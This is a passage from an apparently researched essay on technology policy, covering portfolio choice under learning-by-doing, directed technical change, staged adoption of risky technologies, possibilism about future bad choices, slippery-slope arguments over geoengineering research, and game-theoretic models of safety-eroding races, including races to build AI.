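| Twenty of one design | $1.15 billion | $350 million |
| Ten of each | $1.41 billion | $300 million |

Splitting the order reduces the typical deviation by about $50 million but adds about $260 million to the expected cost. Without learning, splitting would reduce the deviation by 29% and add nothing to the expected cost, which is why splitting is usually good advice for savers.

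A planner who hardly minds uncertainty should put everything into one technology, and a very cautious one should mix them. For planners between these extremes, two very different portfolios can be about equally good, while the mixes between them are worse. In one of the paper's examples, technology A has a learning rate of 29%, while technology B learns faster but has less predictable costs. The best mix is about 80% A and 20% B if B's learning rate is just below 39%, but about 20% A and 80% B if it is just above.

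Nobody can estimate a learning rate that precisely, so the planner may well choose the wrong portfolio. The mistake would cost little, because the two portfolios are worth almost the same near the switching point, but they would leave behind very different industries. A government in this position can therefore choose the portfolio it would rather have later governments inherit.

The size of the future market matters too. Way and colleagues compared a cheap, mature technology with a new one that cost twice as much but had a learning rate of 13% instead of 10%. The planner should ignore the new technology unless future demand was at least 20 times everything built with the new technology so far. The answer also depended on how much weight the planner gave the future. In a version with two periods of perhaps 30 to 40 years each, a planner who did not much mind uncertainty should use only the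 new technology if the second period counted for 90% as much as the first, and only the old one if it counted for 37% as much.

This planner fixes the whole plan in advance, so the model leaves out the benefit of changing course after a disappointing result. The model also assumes in most cases that shocks to the two technologies are independent. If the same event would make both more expensive, mixing them gives less protection.

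### Why markets may neglect alternatives

Acemoglu (2011) argues in *Diversity and Technological Progress* that private inventors may choose a less varied mix of technologies than a planner would, even if they are not short-sighted. Someone who improved electric cars decades before people wanted them would have earned little, because other inventors would probably have improved on that work before the cars sold widely. Patents do not solve this, because an inventor who goes far enough beyond a patented idea owes the patent holder nothing.

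Suppose an engineer divides a year between improving petrol cars and improving electric cars. An improvement to petrol cars is worth $100 million now and another $100 million later if people still drive them. An improvement to electric cars is worth nothing now and $100 million later if people switch to them, which is 50% likely. Before then, there is an 80% chance that somebody else builds on the engineer's work, raises its later value to $150 million and takes all the later revenue.

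| Where the engineer succeeds | Engineer's expected revenue | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol cars | $110 million | $170 million |
| Electric cars | $10 million | $70 million |

If the chance of success rises with the square root of the time spent, the engineer will spend less than 1% of the year on electric cars, but the best share for society is about 14%. Most of the work should still go to petrol cars, but electric cars should get far more than the engineer gives them.

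A patent system that rewarded inventors for everything built on their work would remove the problem, but laser companies would then have to pay royalties to Heisenberg, Einstein and Bohr. Acemoglu thinks differences between researchers help more. Some researchers are unusually optimistic about an alternative technology, are better suited to it or prefer working on it, and a funder could support them.

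The model shows that markets can neglect alternative technologies, but not how often they do. Acemoglu points out that even finding several cases where more variety would have produced better results wouldn't settle how often this happens, because more variety might still have looked like a poor investment beforehand.

### Temporary support

Correcting the neglect may not require permanent support. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that uses a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. In each period, scientists choose which input's machines to improve. They prefer the input with the larger market and the one whose machines are already better, because each success improves a machine by a fixed percentage. But the scarcer input sells for a higher price, which attracts them to it.

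If the clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes, the benefit of working on the more advanced technology outweighs the higher price of the other technology's input, so scientists work on whichever technology is ahead. The dirty technology starts ahead, and without intervention its lead keeps growing. A subsidy can move scientists to the clean technology, and once that technology is far enough ahead, they stay there without the subsidy.

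How easily clean inputs must substitute for dirty ones depends on the policy's goal. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly buyers shift between the two when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, a temporary subsidy can permanently redirect research toward clean technology. Stopping the growth of dirty production as well requires an elasticity of at least 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of machines in production. If that share is one third, the threshold is 1.5. In that example, with an elasticity between 1 and 1.5, research stays focused on clean technology, but the growing economy keeps using more of the dirty input, so the government needs a permanent policy to stop that increase. Below 1, the inputs are complements and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on research.

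The next table shows the cost of delay for an elasticity of 3 and a machine share of one third. Whichever technology gets all the research improves by 10% each period.

| Dirty technology's productivity compared with clean | Periods of subsidy needed | Periods needed to match one period's growth without the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 3 |
| 4 times | 15 | 5 |
| 8 times | 23 | 10 |

The longer the government waits, the further ahead the dirty technology gets, and the longer both the subsidy and the slow growth must last.

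In the model, a technology keeps all its past progress, and each success makes the next one larger. The main estimates from the car patents suggest instead that the effect of a single push fades. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reports ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices. This evidence supports the claim that governments can redirect research, but not that research stays redirected after the support ends.

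### When only use reveals harm

The government in that model already knows which technology is harmful, but in Gans's two-path model it has to find out. A fixed number of scientists work on technologies A and B over two periods. Each additional scientist on a technology adds less than the one before. Some industries suit A better and others suit B. Each technology has the same chance μ of being harmful, independent of the other, and people discover harm only by using the technology.

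If a share x of industries uses a technology for one period and no harm appears, the chance that it is harmful falls from μ to

μ(1 − x)/(μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ)

The chance stays at 40% if no industries use the technology, falls to 25% if half of them do, and falls to zero if all of them do.

This puts an unused technology at a disadvantage. If only A succeeds in the first period, every industry uses it, and the government learns for certain whether it is harmful but learns nothing about B. If A proves safe, most research should continue on A. Even if A proves harmful, improving it further may be better than developing B. In the earlier example, where each success was worth $10 million and the harm cost $15 million, research should still favour a harmful A if B's chance of being harmful is above one third.

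Favouring A here means giving it more than half the scientists, but not all of them. The planner also keeps some scientists on a technology known to be harmful when its rival looks safer, because the industries suited to the harmful technology gain little from the rival.

Even without any harm, leaving research to the market in Gans's model can draw more scientists to the leading technology than the planner would like. Each scientist considers the average reward there and ignores how much joining reduces the others' chances.

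The case for improving a harmful leading technology depends on the size of the harm. If the harm cost $25 million, two successes worth $20 million could not outweigh it, and Gans accepts that a ban would then make more sense. The case also fails if the harm grows in proportion to the technology's quality and exceeds its benefits, because improving the technology then adds more harm than benefit.

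### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their main case that the harm grows this way. In their model, industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the industries using it cannot switch back. People learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

In their numerical example, the initial chance of such a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. If 20 years pass without one, the chance of one ever happening falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The harm in each industry would be one to five times the industry's output from the new technology, and half the industries using it could not give it up. Their formula implies the following dates.

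| How much faster the new technology improves | First industry should adopt | Last industry should adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 percentage points a year | After about 18 years | After a little over 40 years |
| 1.8 percentage points a year | After about 9 years | After almost 60 years |

The faster-improving technology comes into use sooner but takes longer to spread everywhere. A more capable technology would do more damage, and if its benefits will keep growing quickly for a long time, a short delay loses only a small part of them. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that their model's inputs are very uncertain. They also accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse, and that using the technology in a few industries might teach people how to use it safely.

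Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the recommendation to delay depends on the assumption that people can learn about a technology's harms without using it. Suppose a technology at full use brings $10 million in benefits a year and, if it is harmful, also does $25 million of damage. A government chooses what share of the economy uses it this year, then chooses again next year. If learning requires use, the chance of discovering harm equals the share using the technology. If research can reveal the harm without use, the chance is one half. The table gives the best share for the first year.

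| How people learn, and whether they can stop | 35% chance that it is harmful | 42% chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use, and they can stop | 100% | 100% |
| Only through use, and they cannot stop | 62% | 46% |
| Through research, and they can stop | 100% | 0% |
| Through research, and they cannot stop | 0% | 0% |

At 42%, the expected damage is slightly greater than the benefit. Full use is still best if it is the only way to learn about the harm and people can stop, because next year the government can either end the harm or continue with confidence. If people cannot stop, it is better to start with part of the economy. If research can reveal the harm, the government should wait for the results.

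People often learn in both ways. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in a model where a developer may know more than the regulator and may gain more from success, or suffer less from harm, than society does. The regulator limits the developer to the speed at which it would expand the technology itself, given its own evidence, and revises the limit as it learns more. A developer with more to gain or less to lose than society will go slower than the limit only if it has a good reason, so the regulator does not need to force it to go faster.

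Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only one of the policies with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to replace later. The result assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit. It covers how fast one technology should expand, not whether to fund another.

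### When each policy is better

The models conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different decisions. Gans's case for improving a harmful leading technology is about research, while Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay is about use. A government could fund research to make a technology more valuable while limiting how many industries use it.

The underlying disagreement is about whether a technology becomes more harmful as it becomes more capable, whether people can stop using it, and whether anyone can discover its harm without using it. The answers can differ between two harms of the same technology. For example, a laboratory can test a new factory's pollutants but not its effect on local jobs.

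| Situation | Better policy |
|---|---|
| Costs fall quickly with use, demand is large and the planner can tolerate uncertainty | Build mostly one design |
| Early trials are unreliable and a success would be valuable for a long time | Test the alternative several times before giving up |
| People will probably want the alternative later but not yet | Fund research on it now |
| The leader is known to be harmful and a safer alternative is a close substitute | Subsidise the alternative early, until it can compete |
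| The leader's harm is moderate and fixed, and the alternative may well be harmful too | Put more research into the leader |
| Harm grows with capability, people cannot go back, and time or research will reveal it | Adopt slowly |
| Only use will reveal the harm, and people can stop | Adopt early and watch for harm |

It often makes sense for a government choosing between two power station designs to build mostly one and pay for research on the other. Research usually costs much less than construction, so the country gets most of the savings from learning by doing and can still switch. This does not work if the second design improves mainly by being built, as may be true of the newer type of electrolyser. The government then has to order a few stations of that design too, even though each will cost more than another station of the first.

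## Should we allow for later people choosing badly?

Some research is useful if later people use the results wisely and harmful if they don't. A funder has to decide how much to allow for their possible bad choices. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about a simpler case, in which the person choosing now is also the one who may choose badly later.

### Professor Procrastinate

The philosopher Holly Smith introduced the standard example in 1978. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before the student presents it to a possible employer. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask somebody else, get mediocre comments and get a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes it, the student will get no job at all. She is able to write the review, but she would keep putting it off.

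Actualists say that she should decline because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), they compare what would actually happen after each choice, and a second-rate job is better than none. Possibilists say that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could follow over the rest of her life.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. A professor who follows it leaves the student without a job, and possibilists would give her the same advice if the consequences were far worse. Baker points out in *Knowing Yourself* that we don't reason this way about our own interests. Someone who often overeats should not keep junk food in the house, even if keeping it and resisting it would be better still.

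Possibilists reply that the professor ought to agree and write the review, but that if she is not going to write it, she ought to decline. This is sensible, though in practice it brings them close to the actualists about what she should tell the student.

The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people from their obligations because they have a bad character. Baker describes Sarah, who is in a power plant's control room during an emergency. She could save everyone by holding down a lever, but she is afraid of the spider on it. If she tried, she would choose to give up and run, and everyone would die. If she sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half the people will survive. An actualist would tell her to sound the alarm. But she can hardly justify letting half her colleagues die by saying that she would otherwise have let them all die.

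Baker thinks each side can refute the other because ordinary morality contains three commitments that conflict:

- We should avoid situations in which we would do something seriously wrong.
- We are justified in doing what we have decisive moral reason to do.
- We cannot justify a wrong by saying that we would otherwise have freely done something worse.

Under a compromise called securitism, what a person should do depends on what she can secure by deciding now. The professor should agree to write the review if firmly resolving today to write it would ensure that she does. Otherwise she should decline, and treat her future self much as she would treat another unreliable person.

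### Using the chances of later choices

In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman propose weighing each possible later choice by its probability. They argue that if a later choice is really free, there is no fact yet about what the person would choose, only a chance of each option. The person should therefore take the immediate step with the highest expected value.

Suppose a first-rate job is worth 100 to the student, a second-rate job 60 and no job 0. The professor should agree if there is more than a 60% chance that she will write the review. In general, the chance has to be greater than

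(m − w)/(b − w)

where b is the value of the best outcome, w is the value of the worst, and m is the value of playing safe.

Cohen and Timmerman discuss a doctor who can give a patient two injections. The two together cure him, but the first alone harms him. The table uses invented values for two versions of the case.

| Patient's illness | Both injections | Neither | Only the first | Chance of the second injection needed to justify the first |
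|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, but the first injection alone would kill him | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Fatal tomorrow, and the first injection alone would kill him today | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1% |

If there is a 50% chance that the doctor will give the second injection, she should not start treating the mild illness, but she should start treating the fatal one. Most people would probably agree with both answers. An actualist who was sure that the doctor would not finish would tell her not to start in either case, and a possibilist would tell her to start in both.

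Probabilism does not fully answer the objection to actualism. If the professor has only a 5% chance of writing the review, Cohen and Timmerman would also tell her to decline, so her laziness still excuses her from the work. Baker notes that the dilemma remains even if people know only that they would very probably behave badly. But the probabilities are useful whether or not Cohen and Timmerman are right about free will, because a person can be unsure what she will do even if there is already a fact about it.

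### When somebody else makes the later choice

Most of the dispute disappears when the later chooser is somebody else, as is usually the case for a funder. Possibilists care about the best course that the person choosing now can carry out. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, says that what matters is what a person can control. A foundation cannot make a future government's decisions, so it cannot use possibilism to justify assuming that the government will decide well.

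Advice works the same way. A friend who knows that the professor would never finish the review should tell her to decline. Many possibilists accept this. They think the advice is strictly false, but that the friend should give it because doing so is the best the friend can do. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagined a child who always does the opposite of what we say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should not say "turn right".

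A funder can still influence people it does not control. Suppose research on some technology would be worth $60 billion if later governments used the results well, and would do $140 billion of harm if they used them badly. If the chance of good use is 60%, the research has an expected value of −$20 billion. If the funder can also set up an independent body that raises the chance to 80%, the expected value is +$20 billion. The funder should count that improvement only if it can set up the body and expects it to last.

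People may also choose badly if nobody does the research. Suppose that without it there is a 10% chance that a government will use an untested version in an emergency and do $300 billion of harm, and that the research would remove this risk. Not doing the research then has an expected value of −$30 billion, which is $10 billion worse than doing it even without an independent body.

A government planning for its own future is partly in the professor's position. If it says it must not start a research programme because its own agencies would ignore bad results, we can fairly ask why it does not reform the agencies. But different people will be in charge in thirty years, and today's ministers can only predict what they will do or make some options harder for them to take.

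### The slippery slope argument

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The most widely discussed method, stratospheric aerosol injection, is to release tiny reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Research could show future governments whether this is safe, but it could also make them more likely to go ahead even if it is unsafe.

Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, sets out the strongest version of the argument against research as follows:

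1. If we research stratospheric aerosol injection, the research will lead to deployment.
2. We have decisive moral reasons not to deploy it.
3. Therefore, we ought not to research it.

The word "decisive" is essential, because a serious reason against deployment can still be outweighed. Callies accepts that there are serious reasons against it, such as possible harm to people who depend on existing rainfall patterns, but there may also be serious reasons for it.

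Callies doubts that research must lead to deployment. Only about one in nine drug compounds gets from research to development, and South Africa built a nuclear bomb and then dismantled its programme. These examples show that people can stop, but not that they probably would with geoengineering. Drug companies face strict regulators, whereas Callies observed that nobody was regulating geoengineering research. South Africa's decision was unusual, since most countries that have built nuclear weapons still have them.

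He also doubts that the reasons against deployment will always be decisive. He thinks they are decisive today because we know so little about the effects. Whether they will still be decisive in fifty years depends on what those effects are and how bad climate change has become. Learning the effects may require more research.

Callies therefore favours continuing the research with safeguards. A regulator could require separate approval for each stage, for example before a project moves from the laboratory to a field trial. One team could design the best system it can while another looks for faults in it. The public could have a formal say, as a check on insiders who might not want to stop the research.

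### Endangering future people

In *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, McKinnon argues that it is wrong to run a serious risk that research will lead to deployment when there is no means of stopping it. She does not claim that research will lead to deployment.

The harm she means is the termination effect described earlier, the rapid warming after a sudden halt. War, sabotage or a natural disaster could cause such a halt. If governments had used the particles for centuries and done little to cut emissions, people would have almost no time to adapt.

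Research could become locked in to deployment through the usual mechanisms of learning, expectations and sunk investment. McKinnon adds a mechanism specific to this technology, which is that at some point it can be fully tested only by using it on the whole planet. The last stage of research would then also be the first stage of deployment, and no rival method could be fully tested while that test continued.

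McKinnon takes her standard for action from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that we should take precautions without waiting for exact probabilities if the possible loss is massive, we understand how it would happen, the conditions for it are building up, and prevention would not cost too much. She thinks the loss could be massive and that we understand lock-in well enough. She leaves open whether the conditions for lock-in are building up, because that is an empirical question.

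She concludes that any system for governing the research must include people who watch for lock-in and have the power to slow the research or shut it down. She applies this even to computer modelling and laboratory work, but she does not call for a moratorium.

Suppose research starts in 2020 without these safeguards and leads to deployment in 2060. Governments use the time to cut emissions, phase the particles out gradually from 2160, and have a stable climate by 2300. McKinnon says people in 2300 could still complain that we exposed them to an unacceptable risk. We likewise blame drunk drivers for the risk they impose on others, even when they get home without hurting anyone.

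A supporter of research might reply that it is a precaution, since countries may fail to cut their emissions. McKinnon answers that research with a way to stop it is a better precaution than research without one. This is convincing if the safeguards are cheap and effective, but the same momentum could weaken the safeguards. The only people who understand the technology well enough to judge it may be those who work on it, and they may be slow to recommend closing their own programme.

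### The argument as a precaution

Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, thinks Callies has answered an unnecessarily strong version of the argument. On Andow's reading, the worry is that once a large programme exists, moral reasons against deployment will have too little influence on the decision. For example, scientists usually want their projects to continue and may lobby for the technology. If there is a credible threat that this would end in catastrophe, we should take precautions, which could mean not starting the programme unless effective regulation is in place.

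This changes which probability matters. Suppose research is equally likely to find the technology safe or dangerous. The table compares two invented research systems.

| | Chance of deployment if it is safe | Chance of deployment if it is dangerous | Overall chance of deployment | Overall chance of dangerous deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak oversight | 30% | 25% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Strong oversight | 60% | 2% | 31% | 1% |

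Strong oversight makes deployment slightly more likely and dangerous deployment much less likely. Someone who compared oversight systems only by the overall chance of deployment would pick the wrong one. *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection* raises a similar concern about field tests, which might make deployment more likely regardless of what scientists learn from them. It recommends having ways to stop the research in place before the tests begin.

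Andow also criticises how the IPCC's 2022 report handled the question. The report found "low agreement" on whether research would create a slippery slope. But experts can disagree about whether something will happen and still agree that the threat is credible, and only the threat's credibility matters when deciding whether to take precautions.

This approach is weak because it can support both sides. Unchecked warming is also a credible threat of catastrophe, and so is a desperate government using an untested technology. Supporters of research often make this last point. McKinnon replies that testing would not make the technology safe in the hands of a ruthless government, and might make it more dangerous by making it more likely to work. That is true, but most governments that might use it are not ruthless, and they would benefit from knowing its side effects. Precaution cannot settle the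 matter without some view of how likely each threat is.

### Five slopes

"Momentum" refers to several processes, and a safeguard against one may not work against another. *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research* (Tang, 2023) distinguishes five ways early research could lead to deployment. The table adds a possible warning sign for each.

| Slope | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|
| The technology gets cheaper and better, and people are reluctant to abandon what they have spent | Officials defend the next grant by pointing to the last one |
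| People come to see the technology as normal and legitimate | Climate plans start to assume that somebody will use it |
| Research changes who has power | Companies or institutes that depend on the technology start to lobby for it |
| Hype attracts attention and money | Promises grow faster than the evidence |
| Development advances in small steps | Each test is only slightly larger than the last, and nobody ever decides whether to go all the way |

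Requiring approval at every stage can guard against hype, since a regulator can ask for results. It may be less effective against a series of small increases in test size, because each request can look reasonable next to the one before. An upper limit on test size, set at the start, would work better against those.

Tang treats a slippery slope as a process and lock-in as a state it may lead to. None of the five slopes is certain to occur, but Tang thinks the future is too uncertain to rule them out. He also argues that creating some lock-in in the short term is better than leaving these processes unchecked. For example, a treaty that is hard to leave could lock in limits on testing before anyone has much to gain from breaking them.

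### An uphill struggle?

Some experts expect the opposite problem. For *‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?* (2018), Bellamy and Healey brought together sixteen people, mostly from Britain, for a day in London. They came from government, industry, universities and campaign groups. Working in four groups, the participants imagined how four kinds of climate engineering might develop over the next twenty years. Two of these would remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the other two were stratospheric aerosol injection and brightening clouds over the sea.

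The participants foresaw many obstacles. Countries would struggle to agree on rules, and climate models might not be good enough to predict the effects. Those who cooled the planet might have to compensate poor countries whose rainfall changed. One of the two groups that discussed stratospheric aerosol injection doubted that anyone would ever use it but expected research to continue. Bellamy and Healey concluded that governments should do more to encourage responsible research.

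The exercise is useful evidence against the idea that research leads smoothly to deployment, but weaker evidence about the risk that worries McKinnon and Andow. Only two small groups considered the main method, and they looked twenty years ahead, while lock-in could take much longer. Also, an obstacle helps only if it is harder to overcome when the technology is dangerous. A shortage of money holds back safe and dangerous projects alike, and it can end suddenly.

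Some participants described scenarios that did not require international agreement. They thought a small island state might deploy the technology as a protest against rising seas, or that China could deploy it alone at short notice. Bellamy and Healey themselves say people should not dismiss worries about a slippery slope.

Money has since become less of an obstacle. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, by Geoengineering Monitor, a group critical of the technology, lists about €62 million of funding in 2025 from ARIA, a British government research agency, and about €50 million for Stardust Solutions, a company that hopes to profit from the technology. A company with one product has much more to lose from a discouraging result than a public agency, which can publish it and move on. The company's growth is therefore a better sign of a slippery slope than the size of the total budget.

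### What evidence would settle it

| Position | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the research because it will lead to wrongful deployment | The slide is almost certain, and deployment would always be wrong | Similar programmes nearly always went ahead, whatever their results |
| Continue the research with safeguards | Institutions can stop a programme when its results are bad | Regulators or voters have stopped well-funded programmes that had powerful supporters |
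| Slow or close the research once lock-in begins | The conditions for lock-in are building up | Several of the warning signs are getting stronger, and alternatives are losing funds for reasons unrelated to merit |
| Take precautions before starting | There is a credible threat that decision-makers would ignore bad results | There is a realistic path to dangerous deployment, and a delay would not create an equally serious threat |
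| Choose the option with the highest expected value | Research lowers the total expected harm, or brings benefits that exceed any increase | Forecasters estimate the chance and cost of dangerous deployment both with the research and without it |

To estimate the chance that later people will deploy a technology despite a known, serious safety problem, researchers could list large programmes for other technologies that received seriously bad news about safety before deployment, and count how many went ahead without fixing the problem. If 5 out of 50 did, 10% would be a reasonable starting estimate. Forecasters could raise it for a technology that one country can deploy alone, or lower it for one with a strong regulator.

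The list would have to include programmes that ended early and that few people remember, to avoid the bias towards famous cases described earlier.

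## How does the effect change the analysis of a race?

A government that doubts its successors' judgement may decide not to develop a dangerous technology. The usual objection is that a rival will develop it anyway, so holding back would change only who has it first. This objection applies the claim of technological inevitability to a single competitor, and whether it holds depends on how likely the rival is to succeed alone.

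### "If we do not build it, a rival will"

Suppose a rival has a 70% chance of developing the technology within ten years if we do not invest. If we invest, we have an 80% chance of success and the rival's chance rises to 85%. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.15, or 3%. Investing therefore raises the chance that somebody develops the technology from 70% to 97%.

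The objection would be right if the rival were certain to succeed. But the rival's chance of success is 70%, so if we abstain, there is a 30% chance that nobody has the technology in ten years. Investing reduces that chance to 3%. Of the 27-percentage-point reduction, 24 points come from our own programme and 3 from its influence on the rival.

The outcomes may not be independent, because both programmes could fail for the same reason. If the rival succeeds in every case where we do, the chance that at least one of us succeeds is 85%. Investing then adds only 15 percentage points to that chance, entirely by making the rival more likely to succeed.

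Our investment can help a rival. The rival may read our results, hire our engineers or learn from our success that the technology can work. It may also be alarmed by our programme and spend more on its own.

A strong lead can have the opposite effect. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions research on patent races, going back to the 1980s, in which competitors who fall behind may become discouraged. Suppose our programme has a 50% chance of success, and the rival sees our head start and cuts back until its own chance is 30%. The chance that somebody succeeds is then 65%, so investing has made the technology slightly less likely. But a programme with only a 50% chance of success would rarely discourage a rival that much. If our chance is 80%, investing makes the technology more likely even if the rival gives up completely.

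### Arriving first

Investing may still be right if we would handle the technology more safely than the rival. Suppose the technology leads to disaster 30% of the time if the rival develops it first and 10% of the time if we do. Suppose also that when both programmes succeed, we finish first three times out of four.

| | We are first | The rival is first | Nobody succeeds | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
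| We abstain | 0% | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| We invest | 63% | 34% | 3% | 16.5% |
| We invest, and the rival cuts corners to keep up (45% risk) | 63% | 34% | 3% | 21.6% |
| We invest, but our own risk is really 20% | 63% | 34% | 3% | 22.8% |

Investing makes the technology much more likely and disaster less likely, as long as the rival does not become more reckless and our own risk is below about 17%. A small mistake about either condition would reverse the conclusion.

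Both sides can make this argument, but if each believes it is the safer one, at least one is wrong. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the extra reason to go first a "saviour premium". It equals the cost of a disaster multiplied by how much more likely a developer thinks its own version is to be safe than its rival's. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the developer thinks its version is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, the premium is $10 billion. The premium grows with the cost of the disaster, so the people who fear the technology most may have the strongest reason to hurry.

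### A race that somebody always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early and influential model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

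Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and we are ahead by 0.3. If we choose safety s, the rival can beat us only by choosing slightly less than s − 0.3. Beating us is therefore worth about s − 0.3 to the rival, while letting us win is worth s(1 − e). The rival will undercut us if e × s is more than 0.3, so the most safety we can choose without being undercut is 0.3/e. With complete enmity (e = 1), that is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, it is 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If e is 0.3 or less, we can be completely safe.

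This race can be more dangerous when the teams know more about their capabilities. Suppose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is complete. If two teams know nothing about either capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages 67%. The chance is also 67% for three teams that know nothing, because each team chooses a lower safety level when it has more competitors.

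The model assumes that some team always finishes, so no team can change the chance that the technology arrives. It also assumes that all the teams are building the same thing and that each makes its choice only once. The model shows how competition can erode safety, but it cannot be used to answer the objection about rivals, because it assumes that the objection is correct.

### Does a shared catastrophe deter racing?

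Tan argues that even a very large danger would not make everybody slow down if it threatened everyone equally.

In Tan's model, two players can each deploy a technology. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first player to deploy gains $50 billion and the other gets nothing. If not, each loses $100 billion. The expected results are

- −$35 billion for a player that deploys first
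- −$50 billion for a player that waits while the other deploys
- zero for both if neither deploys

A player that compares only the first two deploys, although it expects to lose $35 billion. Raising the cost of the disaster to $1 trillion changes the figures to −$485 billion and −$500 billion, but the difference is still $15 billion. Each player's loss from the disaster is the same whoever deploys, so it cancels out of the comparison, and each player wants to be first whenever the prize is worth more than $20 billion. With the $100 billion disaster, deployment would be worthwhile for the player that deploys only if the prize exceeded $120 billion, and for the two together only if it exceeded $220 billion.

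The cancellation depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy with probability q. Waiting then costs $50 billion × q on average, and deploying first is better only if q is above 70%. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, that threshold rises to 97%. The size of the disaster therefore matters again if there is a real chance that the rival will hold back.

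Tan accepts that players who have not yet started racing might cooperate, and cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which they cooperate if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan's own model describes a race already under way, and there Tan recommends changing what the players stand to gain or lose, such as by sharing the prize. In the example, giving the loser about 45% of the prize would raise the point at which players rush to deploy from $20 billion to $220 billion, the level that is best for both.

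Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop a technology and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can support. If it goes further, a disaster may happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

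Suppose a year of development at top speed adds 40 percentage points to a firm's profit growth and takes 20 points from its rival's. Suppose also that safety research advances at half the top speed, and that the yearly risk is the same whenever the leading firm goes beyond the safe level.

If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, each firm's profits grow faster by half of 40 − 20, or 10 points a year. If the yearly risk of disaster is below 10%, racing is worth it to both, and neither will keep to the safe pace for long. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up half of 40, or 20 points a year. If the risk is above 20%, slowing down is worthwhile even at that loss until the rival catches up, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. Between 10% and 20%, the firms may settle into both racing or both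 keeping to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

Even when the risk is high, the firms may keep racing if they start far beyond the safe level, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long.

The two models differ mainly in what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's model, the other side immediately takes the same gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader that pauses reduces the danger at once, and its rival needs time to catch up. The leader can also resume later, and a firm that comes second does not lose everything.

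Tan varies the cost of a disaster, whereas Fudenberg and Koh vary its likelihood, but this difference explains little of the disagreement. In the example, reducing the chance of safety from 50% to 25% would raise Tan's threshold only from $20 billion to $40 billion.

Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit AI companies better as long as each new model is one of many products and a company can recover from coming second. Tan's assumptions would fit better if one deployment could give its owner permanent dominance. People who expect such a deployment will act as if they are in Tan's race, even if they are wrong.

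| Model | What each side chooses | What happens if one side holds back | Can they choose another technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | How much safety to include, once | Another team wins | No |
| Tan | Whether to deploy first | The rival deploys at the same risk | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to develop, at every moment | The danger falls until the rival catches up | No |

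The models also differ on whether openness makes a race safer. Knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes the one-off race more dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps firms keep to a safe pace, because each can respond if the other speeds up. If the yearly risk is 15% and firms discount future profits at 25% a year, their formula implies that the safe pace can last as long as neither firm can hide its progress for more than about four years. If the risk is 11%, the limit is about eight months. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while everybody is far from finishing, but fears it could set off a sprint when a laggard sees that its rival has nearly finished.

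### Which technology do rivals race towards?

Competition can also change which technology people develop. Suppose two companies can each work on one of two power station designs. Design A takes two years and is worth $60 million, while design B takes four years and is worth $100 million. The first company to finish either design takes the whole market permanently. If both finish at the same time, each has an even chance of taking the market.

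| | The other company works on A | The other company works on B |
|---|---|---|
| Work on A | $30 million | $60 million |
| Work on B | Nothing | $50 million |

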